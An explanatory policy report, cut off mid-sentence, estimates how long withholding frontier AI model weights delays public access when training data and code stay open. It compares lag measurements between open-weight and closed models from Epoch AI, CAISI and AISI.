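# How much delay withholding frontier AI weights buys when training data and code stay open

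## What is withheld, what stays open, and what counts as delay

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer finds by training. Anyone who has a copy can run, study and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers put their weights online for anyone to download, but the companies with the most capable models mostly keep theirs private and sell access over the internet.

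Training software, large text datasets and papers explaining the methods can all stay public when a model's weights are withheld. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) is a small, direct example. Anyone can download the research project's code, training recipes and test results, along with the weights for 16 of its models. Another 48 models were not cleared for release, so anyone who wants one has to train it again.

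Missing weights are a nuisance when they belong to a research model, but withholding them can be a policy for one of the world's strongest models. A developer or government holds back the weights, leaves the datasets, code and papers public, and hopes that the capability reaches the public later than it otherwise would. The length of the delay depends on how hard the model is to rebuild and on what other developers were going to publish anyway.

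### What a replicator needs

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then prepares the resulting "base model" for use. Developers train it further on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check the answer and assign the reward. A training environment is a set of such tasks and the software that runs and checks them.

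Post-training uses less computing power ("compute") than pretraining but more human labour. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting models run for longer before they answer. Someone who can replicate only the pretraining therefore gets less of the finished product than they would have a few years ago. Replicating a finished model takes data, training code, compute, know-how and post-training environments.

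Open material covers data and code best. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss model whose makers published every training dataset for download, along with the code for pretraining, post-training and evaluation. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with data mixtures, training code and a saved copy of the model from each major stage, including reinforcement learning. A replicator can therefore start with a working pipeline.

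However, this pipeline is for a different developer's model. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters (a model's parameters are its weights), under a tenth as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020. Size alone doesn't determine capability, but the recipe is clearly not that of a current frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited public knowledge of how developers build frontier models, including patchy disclosure about training data. When people say that data and code "stay open", they usually mean public data and code in general, and seldom the exact data and code used to build the withheld model. Published post-training data and code give a replicator a starting point, but the replicator probably has to build or buy the environments, meaning the tasks on which a leading laboratory trained its own model.

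Compute, unlike data and code, cannot be released for download. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same expert review, and chips account for much of the difficulty. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the release of a 120-billion-parameter model with its training code, says users can follow the code from beginning to end if they supply their own data, compute and storage.

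The same release shows how some know-how goes unpublished. Its developers kept logs, checkpoints and records of training sessions that show how they produced the model in more detail than the code can. Papers describe the method, but the judgement about what to do when a training run goes wrong mostly stays with the people who worked on it.

The best historical evidence on what slows replicators is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022 on how models like GPT-3 spread. It ranks compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the next. Data was much cheaper. Assembling GPT-3's raw dataset cost an estimated $660,000, and total compute for a typical project of this kind cost roughly 31 times that. Money could also partly substitute for skill, and skill for money. With about $2 million for compute, replicating GPT-3 would have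 required the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, four people with two years of collective experience could have done it, because they could afford more failed attempts.

That ranking has two limits. It predates the rise of reinforcement learning, so it omits environments. Also, algorithmic insights ranked as a minor obstacle largely because researchers had published most of them. The finding therefore applies to the case considered here, in which papers stay open, but it is no evidence that closing the papers would make no difference.

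### Open weights, full openness and replicas

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Companies often call both "open source", but the difference matters a good deal to someone trying to replicate a model, because having only the weights of a finished model doesn't show them how to train the next one.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, an explainer from a French technology site, the definition requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to publish the dataset itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable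 open releases and found that none supplied the required description.

A from-scratch replica is a model trained anew, without the withheld model's weights, to match that model's capability. Rethink Priorities used a narrower definition, which also requires the replica to have the identical architecture and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The architecture doesn't matter for determining when a capability becomes public.

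The measured delay depends on how strictly one reads "equal" and "public". Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, published OPT-175B, which Rethink Priorities judges equally good. But researchers had to apply for the weights. In November 2022, some 30 months after the paper, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. If the concern is misuse, "public" should mean that anyone can download the weights immediately, because requiring an application is itself a control.

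Publishing weights is also permanent, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish later. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. It loses these controls once the weights are out, and users can remove much of the model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and whose release OpenAI could not have reversed. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users will find the file elsewhere.

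### Lag and delay

Suppose laboratory A finishes a model in January and keeps the weights private. In May a rival, B, publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and B would have done so in May whatever A did.

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open one reaching it. Here it is four months, about the average that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports for the strongest real models since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare using the closed model before an equally capable open one is available to everyone.

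Delay, by contrast, is the extra wait that withholding causes. Calculating it requires knowing what would have become public, and when, if nobody had withheld A's weights. No benchmark measures that, so the table works through the example under four assumptions.

| What happens if nobody holds A's weights back | Equal model public without withholding | Equal model public with withholding | Lag | Delay |
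|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publishes in January | January | May | 4 months | 4 months |
| A publishes in March, after safety tests | March | May | 4 months | 2 months |
| A keeps the weights private anyway, for commercial reasons | May | May | 4 months | None |
| A publishes in January, and a third laboratory publishes an equal model that same month | January | January | None | None |

The first three rows all show a lag of four months, but the delay ranges from zero to four months, so release dates alone cannot distinguish them. The third row deserves legislators' attention because it describes a law prohibiting a publication that nobody had planned.

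The delay also depends on whom a restriction binds. If a government barred B as well as A from publishing, B's May release would drop out of the table, and the public would wait for the next release. If that were a from-scratch replica in November, and A would otherwise have published in January, the delay would be ten months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same kind of comparison for harm. It uses "marginal risk" to mean how much a release adds to the danger that existing models already pose, and warns that this is complex to assess in practice and that small increases can add up to a large one. A similar problem arises with delay if three laboratories each expect one of the others to publish within weeks. Each will see its own restraint as worthless, even though restraint by all three might be very valuable.

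### Five routes to an open equal

A withheld capability can reach the public by several routes, and the earliest to deliver fixes the date.

- **A from-scratch replica.** Someone sets out to rebuild the model, as Meta did with GPT-3.
- **A rival's release.** Another developer reaches the same level with its own model and publishes the weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, matched the score of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 on the day its weights came out in November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. He adds that laboratories may have reached such scores earlier in private, in which case the true lag is longer.
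- **Distillation.** A developer trains its model on the outputs of the stronger one. This needs no weights, only access to the answers, so a company that keeps the weights and sells the service leaves the route open. It cannot push past the best existing model, but it can spread what that model does.
- **Theft or a leak.** The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.
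- **Later release by the owner.** The developer of GLM-5.3 gave access to vetted security partners first and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

The routes overlap in practice. A rival may use distillation for part of its training and public code for the rest, and then the release has more than one cause.

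With the routes in hand, the arithmetic fits on one line. Let *P* be the date on which the owner would have published without the restriction, and *R* the earliest date on which any route delivers an equal open model with the restriction in force. Then

delay = max(0, *R* − *P*).

The delay is zero if the owner would never have published the weights, or would have published them only after *R*. An owner cannot publish a model before it exists, so the delay cannot exceed the lag under the restriction, provided that lag is counted from the day the model first worked and not from the day customers could buy it.

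The decision to withhold can change *R*. The clearest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, releasing only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

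By then a group at Brown University had published its own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that they built it because OpenAI had refused to release its largest version. OpenAI had also withheld its dataset and training code, so they had to reconstruct the dataset themselves and had less to work with than a replicator would if data and code had stayed open. Another student, at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. His copy did not change *R*, because an unpublished replica is not an open model.

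Both dates are known well enough here to estimate the delay. Solaiman and colleagues present the staged release as the alternative to publishing everything in February, so *P* is February. The Brown model appeared between OpenAI's August and November releases, so the delay was between six and nine months. That assumes the replica was as good as the original, and Solaiman and colleagues call it only "a similar model". If it fell short, an equal model could still have appeared before November, since OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August.

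The reconstructed dataset remained in use after the episode. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the dataset's makers describe millions of downloads a month. Two students had released it as a public substitute because OpenAI kept its own data private, and later replicators could start from it.

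## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The delay from withholding weights cannot exceed the time open-weight models take to catch up, so past lags give a rough ceiling on it, unless the restriction also applies to the rivals who would have caught up. In 2026 that ceiling was low, with most estimates putting open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. A good part of the spread comes from differences in the tests used and in what counted as catching up.

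### Timing one model against another

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare one pair of models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores. The lag was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

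The lag between one pair of models may be a fluke, so analysts measure it over many benchmarks. They take scores at intervals of, say, 5% and measure the time between the first closed model passing each score and the first open model passing it. This takes judgement, because testers seldom run every model on every benchmark. If nobody ran the open model that would probably have passed 60% first, the measured lag at 60% is too long and the analyst has to discard it.

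This method lengthens the measured lag when one open model passes several marks at once. Suppose closed models pass 20% in July and 30% in November, and no open model passes either mark until a single release passes both in April. The lags are nine months and five months, which average seven. But the new open model equals a closed model from November, so one could just as well say it is five months behind. The average instead measures how long gaps lasted before open models closed them.

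A lag can be assigned to the release date of either model. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be assigned to January 2025, as the age of the closed model when R1 equalled it (a backward-looking lag), or to September 2024, as the time the public then waited for an open equal to o1-preview (a forward-looking lag). Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model today wants the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure yet because the wait has only started.

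An average of how long open models take to match recent closed ones will be too short if it counts only the levels they have already matched. For levels that closed models reached in the past six months, every wait that has ended is necessarily shorter than six months, and the longer waits are left out because they haven't ended yet. The cyber results of 2026 show how much this could matter. AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing in two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the best open model it had tested was at the level of closed models from February or earlier, so an average calculated that month would have left out the April jumps, which defenders cared about most.

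Most of the estimates below are backward-looking lags, which avoid this problem. But using them to predict the next gap assumes that it will last about as long as the last one.

### Putting every model on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the lag can be measured without timing each benchmark separately. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

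In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to calculate how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's strongest model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

The measured lag depends on what "significantly" means here. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because an open model can qualify with a lower score, as long as it isn't clearly worse. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

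The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 lagged by five months on release day. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so without one it would have reached 6.3 months by 28 May. An average over calendar days is therefore longer than an average over release days, and the two are not interchangeable.

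The index also gives the gap in points, which avoids having to define when an open model has caught up. Over the same period, open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI separately found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap is about seven months, and the confidence interval is about six to nine months. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the well-known four-month figure is at the low end of what Epoch's own data support.

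The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, uses a scale that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Its statistical method, item response theory, assigns every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. On this scale, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A lead of *D* points therefore multiplies the odds by

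10^(*D*/400).

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had a rating of about 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that April, had about 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To convert the gap to months, one plots the ratings of the leading closed models against their release dates and finds when they reached the open model's rating.

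An index or rating lets researchers compare models that were not all run on the same tests, but the scores can change from one edition to the next. In one edition of the ECI, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was 2.2 points behind OpenAI's o3. In a later edition it was 0.8 points behind, though neither model had changed. Under a rule that treats models within one point as equal, DeepSeek-V3.2 had caught up with o3 in the later edition but not in the earlier one.

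### Estimates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about one year. By October 2025 its estimate was an average of 3.5 months, which it rounded to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Much of this drop must come from a change of method rather than from open models catching up, because the later figure is an average over the whole period since January 2023, including the time when the lag was supposedly a year.

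The gap has also varied widely around that average. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. But the gap briefly vanished in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model only a month older. It reopened that September when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Epoch describes its May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag as slightly larger than its October estimate. The increase could be real, but the two estimates aren't enough to establish it, because the October one averaged over levels of capability, the May one averaged over days, and the October interval easily contains four months.

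CAISI estimated longer lags. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly the time since GPT-5's release. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, so its lag was about six months. CAISI considered it probably the best open-weight model at the time, so it is the better guide to the open frontier.

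In spring 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and by 4–6 months on public ones. These estimates come from about 110 lags across 17 benchmarks, where each lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. The source data are uneven because some of the older scores come from the developers themselves and several of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private.

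AISI looked at cyber capability alone. It gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering software or exploiting a web page, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

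AISI regards the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of a long operation. An assessment by CAISI, a US agency, supports AISI's estimate for the narrow tasks. CAISI likened GLM-5.2's cyber capability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models AISI had matched it to, which again implies a four-month lag.

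Epoch AI's figure for cyber capabilities is a little longer. In October 2026 it found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Another way to measure the lag is to estimate how long tasks take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. 4o4-ai, relaying an account by Jack Clark, reports that researchers who did this for offensive cyber tasks estimated that GLM-5, a February 2026 model, was 5.7 months behind.

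Epoch tested whether models can reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but did not give a lag in months.

| Who measured | Date | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
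| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under strict matching; 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First passes on 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private and public tests separately | 8–10 months private, 4–6 public |
| 4o4-ai, relaying Clark | 2026 | GLM-5, length of cyber task | 5.7 months |
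| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber | Well below the closed frontier; no figure in months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

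Six months is a reasonable working figure for how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in general capability in the first half of 2026. Epoch's strict rule and CAISI's match for GLM-5.2 both give that figure, and the eight-point gap converts to not much more. The evidence for cyber capability is about as good and covers much the same range.

It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but in the first-pass data the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both private and public benchmarks. Epoch's October cyber result is at the long end of AISI's July range, which would make sense if open developers had been slow to reproduce the jump of April 2026. AISI had warned that its own result could not be used to predict whether they would. But Epoch and AISI use different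 tests, so the difference may not reflect a real change in the lag.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was widely tested, and its lag behind closed models varied with the test. DeepSeek's own report described it as competitive with the American frontier. On narrow cyber tasks, AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's main cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when new, so its lag there was more than seven months. CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months.

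Some of this comes from developers training towards public tests. A developer can do this without cheating, by practising on similar problems or keeping whichever changes raise the score. It may also fail to remove the test questions from its training data. Either way, the model improves more on the benchmark than at the work the benchmark represents. DeepSeek's report showed rough parity on benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen itself. CAISI ran others that the report hadn't featured, and V4 fell behind American models on several, including a software test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, to avoid picking unflattering ones.

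GLM-5.2 also trails GPT-5.5 by much more on a private coding benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private benchmark, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

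Privacy can't be the whole explanation, though. CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles is public, and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on it against 70.5% for GPT-5.5. Both models scored above 95% on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, which are so easy for current models that they can hardly separate them. The gap tends to appear on hard tasks with many steps, and private benchmarks often consist of such tasks, so a correction for privacy alone will be too large.

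The measured lag also varies by domain, but not in a consistent direction. Epoch AI finds a longer lag on cyber than on general capability, while CAISI finds a shorter one on cyber for GLM-5.2. The lag probably depends more on which tasks a cyber score includes than on the "cyber" label. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. AISI's narrow tasks are more varied and include some that a technically minded non-expert could solve.

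Some errors make open models look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run an open model through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service. Hosting companies sometimes set up a model badly, which may lower its scores without causing any obvious failure. To guard against this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

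Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. When CAISI left out a short paragraph on answer formatting that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Closed models are probably underestimated less, because their developers tune the service that evaluators use.

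Luck also makes the gap look longer when analysts measure it by the dates on which open and closed models first passed a mark. The first recorded pass is often lucky, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at an early pass. Closed models may also have benefited from leaked questions on two of the benchmark families in the private group, where closed developers had some access to the questions or their services had received them during testing. The 8–10 month estimate may therefore be somewhat too long.

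Unreleased models have the opposite effect, making the measured lag too short. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. An index can only measure the lag from when outsiders have tested a model. If a laboratory used a model privately for three months before selling access, a measured lag of six months is really nine. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how long this private use usually lasts. For anyone who treats the measured lag as the maximum delay, this error matters most.

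### Chinese and American models

Journalists and politicians more often discuss the lag between China and the United States. It is nearly the same as the lag between open and closed models, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

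The seven-month lag is twice Epoch's October 2025 average for open models on the same index, probably because of two differences in method. The comparison between countries treats models as equal only if their scores are within one point, whereas the October comparison accepted any difference that wasn't statistically significant. The October comparison also included Meta's open models. Counting only Chinese open models makes the measured lag noticeably longer before the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but makes little difference after that, since Chinese developers have supplied most of the leading open models.

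An American ban on publishing weights would bind few of the developers who have recently released the most capable open-weight models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it already noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Once a developer in any country publishes a comparable model, everyone can use it, so the delay that withholding can buy is limited by how far open models trail closed ones, not by how far one country trails another.

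### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap had closed

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Fable 5 had come out only in June, so if Kimi K3 really was its equal, an open model had come within weeks of the closed frontier. Officials and executives had been counting on a gap of six to twelve months.

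The evidence for this was thin at the time. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on launch day, cautioned that the model had been out for only hours and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how well it does real work. Moonshot's own results were also less dramatic than the headlines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks that the company had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat the strongest competitor, Fable 5, on only 12, even though Moonshot had an incentive to choose flattering tests.

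A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint cyber tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can for each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

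In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one out of ten attempts. Only a handful of closed models had finished it before, and the most reliable of them did so in six or seven out of ten.

The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but their results can be compared with CAISI's earlier ones to get a rough lower bound. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 40.7% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. Kimi K3 scored only 32%, so on this test it was more than three months behind by the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The scores come from two reports whose figures for GLM-5.2 differ slightly (21.4% and 24%), but that difference is too small to account for the gap of nearly nine points. The Decoder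 considered the Kimi K3 result consistent with AISI's figure of four to seven months, and thought it supported allegations that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

The claim of a gap of weeks is therefore wrong for cyber capability. It is unproven for general capability, because the institutes tested only cyber capability, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited even those tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a reason to doubt the general claim, because its developer had also reported rough equality three months earlier, and CAISI then found an eight-month gap.

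The newest result again supports the claim, with a better measure of the lag. Raschka's November 2026 figure of 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro counts to the day the weights came out, not to an announcement. It is the shortest recent lag in the table by a clear margin. But it is based on one pair of models matching on a score, without the private tests on which earlier open models lost ground. If private testing confirms it, six months will be out of date as a working figure. Until then, it is a reason to put more weight on the lower half of the range.

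Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, even when the weights are public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and needs a cluster of specialised chips that most individuals would have to rent. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. A company or a state can use a large open-weight model as soon as it has downloaded the file, while a hobbyist with one graphics card may have to wait longer for a small model that performs as well.

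## How far models built from open data and code trail the frontier

The working figure of six months applies to models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, whose makers publish the weights but keep most of what went into them private. Open-weight models are usually released this way, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*.

The lag of open-weight models measures how fast well-funded rivals catch up using private material, so it is poor evidence of what public data and code can achieve by themselves. Fully open models are a better test. In mid-2026 the best of them was about ten months behind the closed frontier, but that estimate depends on a rough conversion between two indexes, and the lag could plausibly be seven to fourteen months.

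### What the developers publish

Ai2, an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything about its models. It released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 November 2025, and updated it to Olmo 3.1 that December, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. Ai2 (2025) puts the training set at 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and says it has released all of it. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an announcement by one of the developers, says the release also includes training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

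Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, publishes an *Openness Index* that rates models from 0 to 100 on disclosure and licensing, not capability. Olmo 3.1 32B Think and the Swiss model Apertus 70B Instruct both score 89, and the closed model GPT-5 nano scores 6.

NVIDIA is a borderline case. On 4 June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model that has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026) describes the family as having open weights, training data and recipes, and the newsletter article *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* also lists the data and code as freely available. But an older and much smaller Nemotron scored only 67 for openness from Artificial Analysis (2025), which credited it with detailed technical reports, open tools and some published datasets, less than Ai2 provides.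 NVIDIA may have disclosed more about Ultra, but Ultra is still weaker evidence than Olmo of what someone could build from published data alone.

The largest release that claims full openness came from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a university in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 it published six K2 Horizon models, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* that the release included the training data, but a day later Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the promised data was still missing.

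By 16 November the developers were describing a complete release. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists the pretraining data, the logs, checkpoints from every stage, all the code for training and evaluation, and the data-production pipelines, which other developers seldom disclose. The weights may therefore have been public for up to ten weeks before a replicator had everything else, so the date K2 Horizon became fully open is uncertain by that much.

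Neither Ai2 nor NVIDIA had released a stronger successor by the start of December. Ai2 released five language models on 30 November, but they have at most 2.7 billion parameters and are meant for research on modest hardware, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. NVIDIA expects to release Nemotron 4 Super, the first of its next generation, in early 2027.

### A lag worked in full

In March 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. According to Ai2, it was the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, on 18 July 2024.

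But GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model, and other closed models had reached its level earlier, so the lag should be measured from the first of them. GPT-4o mini scores 127.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, the first closed model above that is the 9 April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only one point lower than GPT-4o mini, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores.

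| Closed model that starts the clock | Released | ECI score | Lag of Olmo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, which Ai2 chose for comparison | July 2024 | 127.0 | 8 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the first with a higher score | April 2024 | 127.6 | 11 months |
| GPT-4, if a near-tie counts | March 2023 | 126.0 | 24 months |

Eleven months is the best of these figures because it starts from the first closed model that had clearly reached the level. The 24-month figure shows how much a one-point tolerance can change the estimate when the frontier has barely moved for a year, as happened after GPT-4. All three figures depend on Ai2's own comparison with GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked closer to the frontier in its developer's tests than in outside tests. If the same is true of Olmo 2, its real lag was longer than these figures suggest.

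Reasoning models provide another early measure. The open-weight R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Olmo 3, which Interconnects describes as the first fully open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters or more, came out 14 months after o1-preview. That is how long the technique took to reach a fully open model of that size, but it doesn't establish that Olmo 3 equalled o1-preview.

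### Nemotron 3 Ultra and K2 Horizon

Artificial Analysis (2026) has independently scored the 2026 models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, as the ECI does. In June 2026, it reported a score of 47.7 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, well ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (33.3) but behind the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 (53.9).

Artificial Analysis revises this index, and scores from different editions can't be mixed. One way to date Nemotron's score is to convert it to the ECI, on which Epoch has scored many closed models together. Two models have scores on both indexes. Gpt-oss-120b has 33.3 on one and 140.8 on the other, and Kimi K2.6 has 53.9 and 151.6. If the relationship between the indexes is a straight line, Nemotron's equivalent ECI score is

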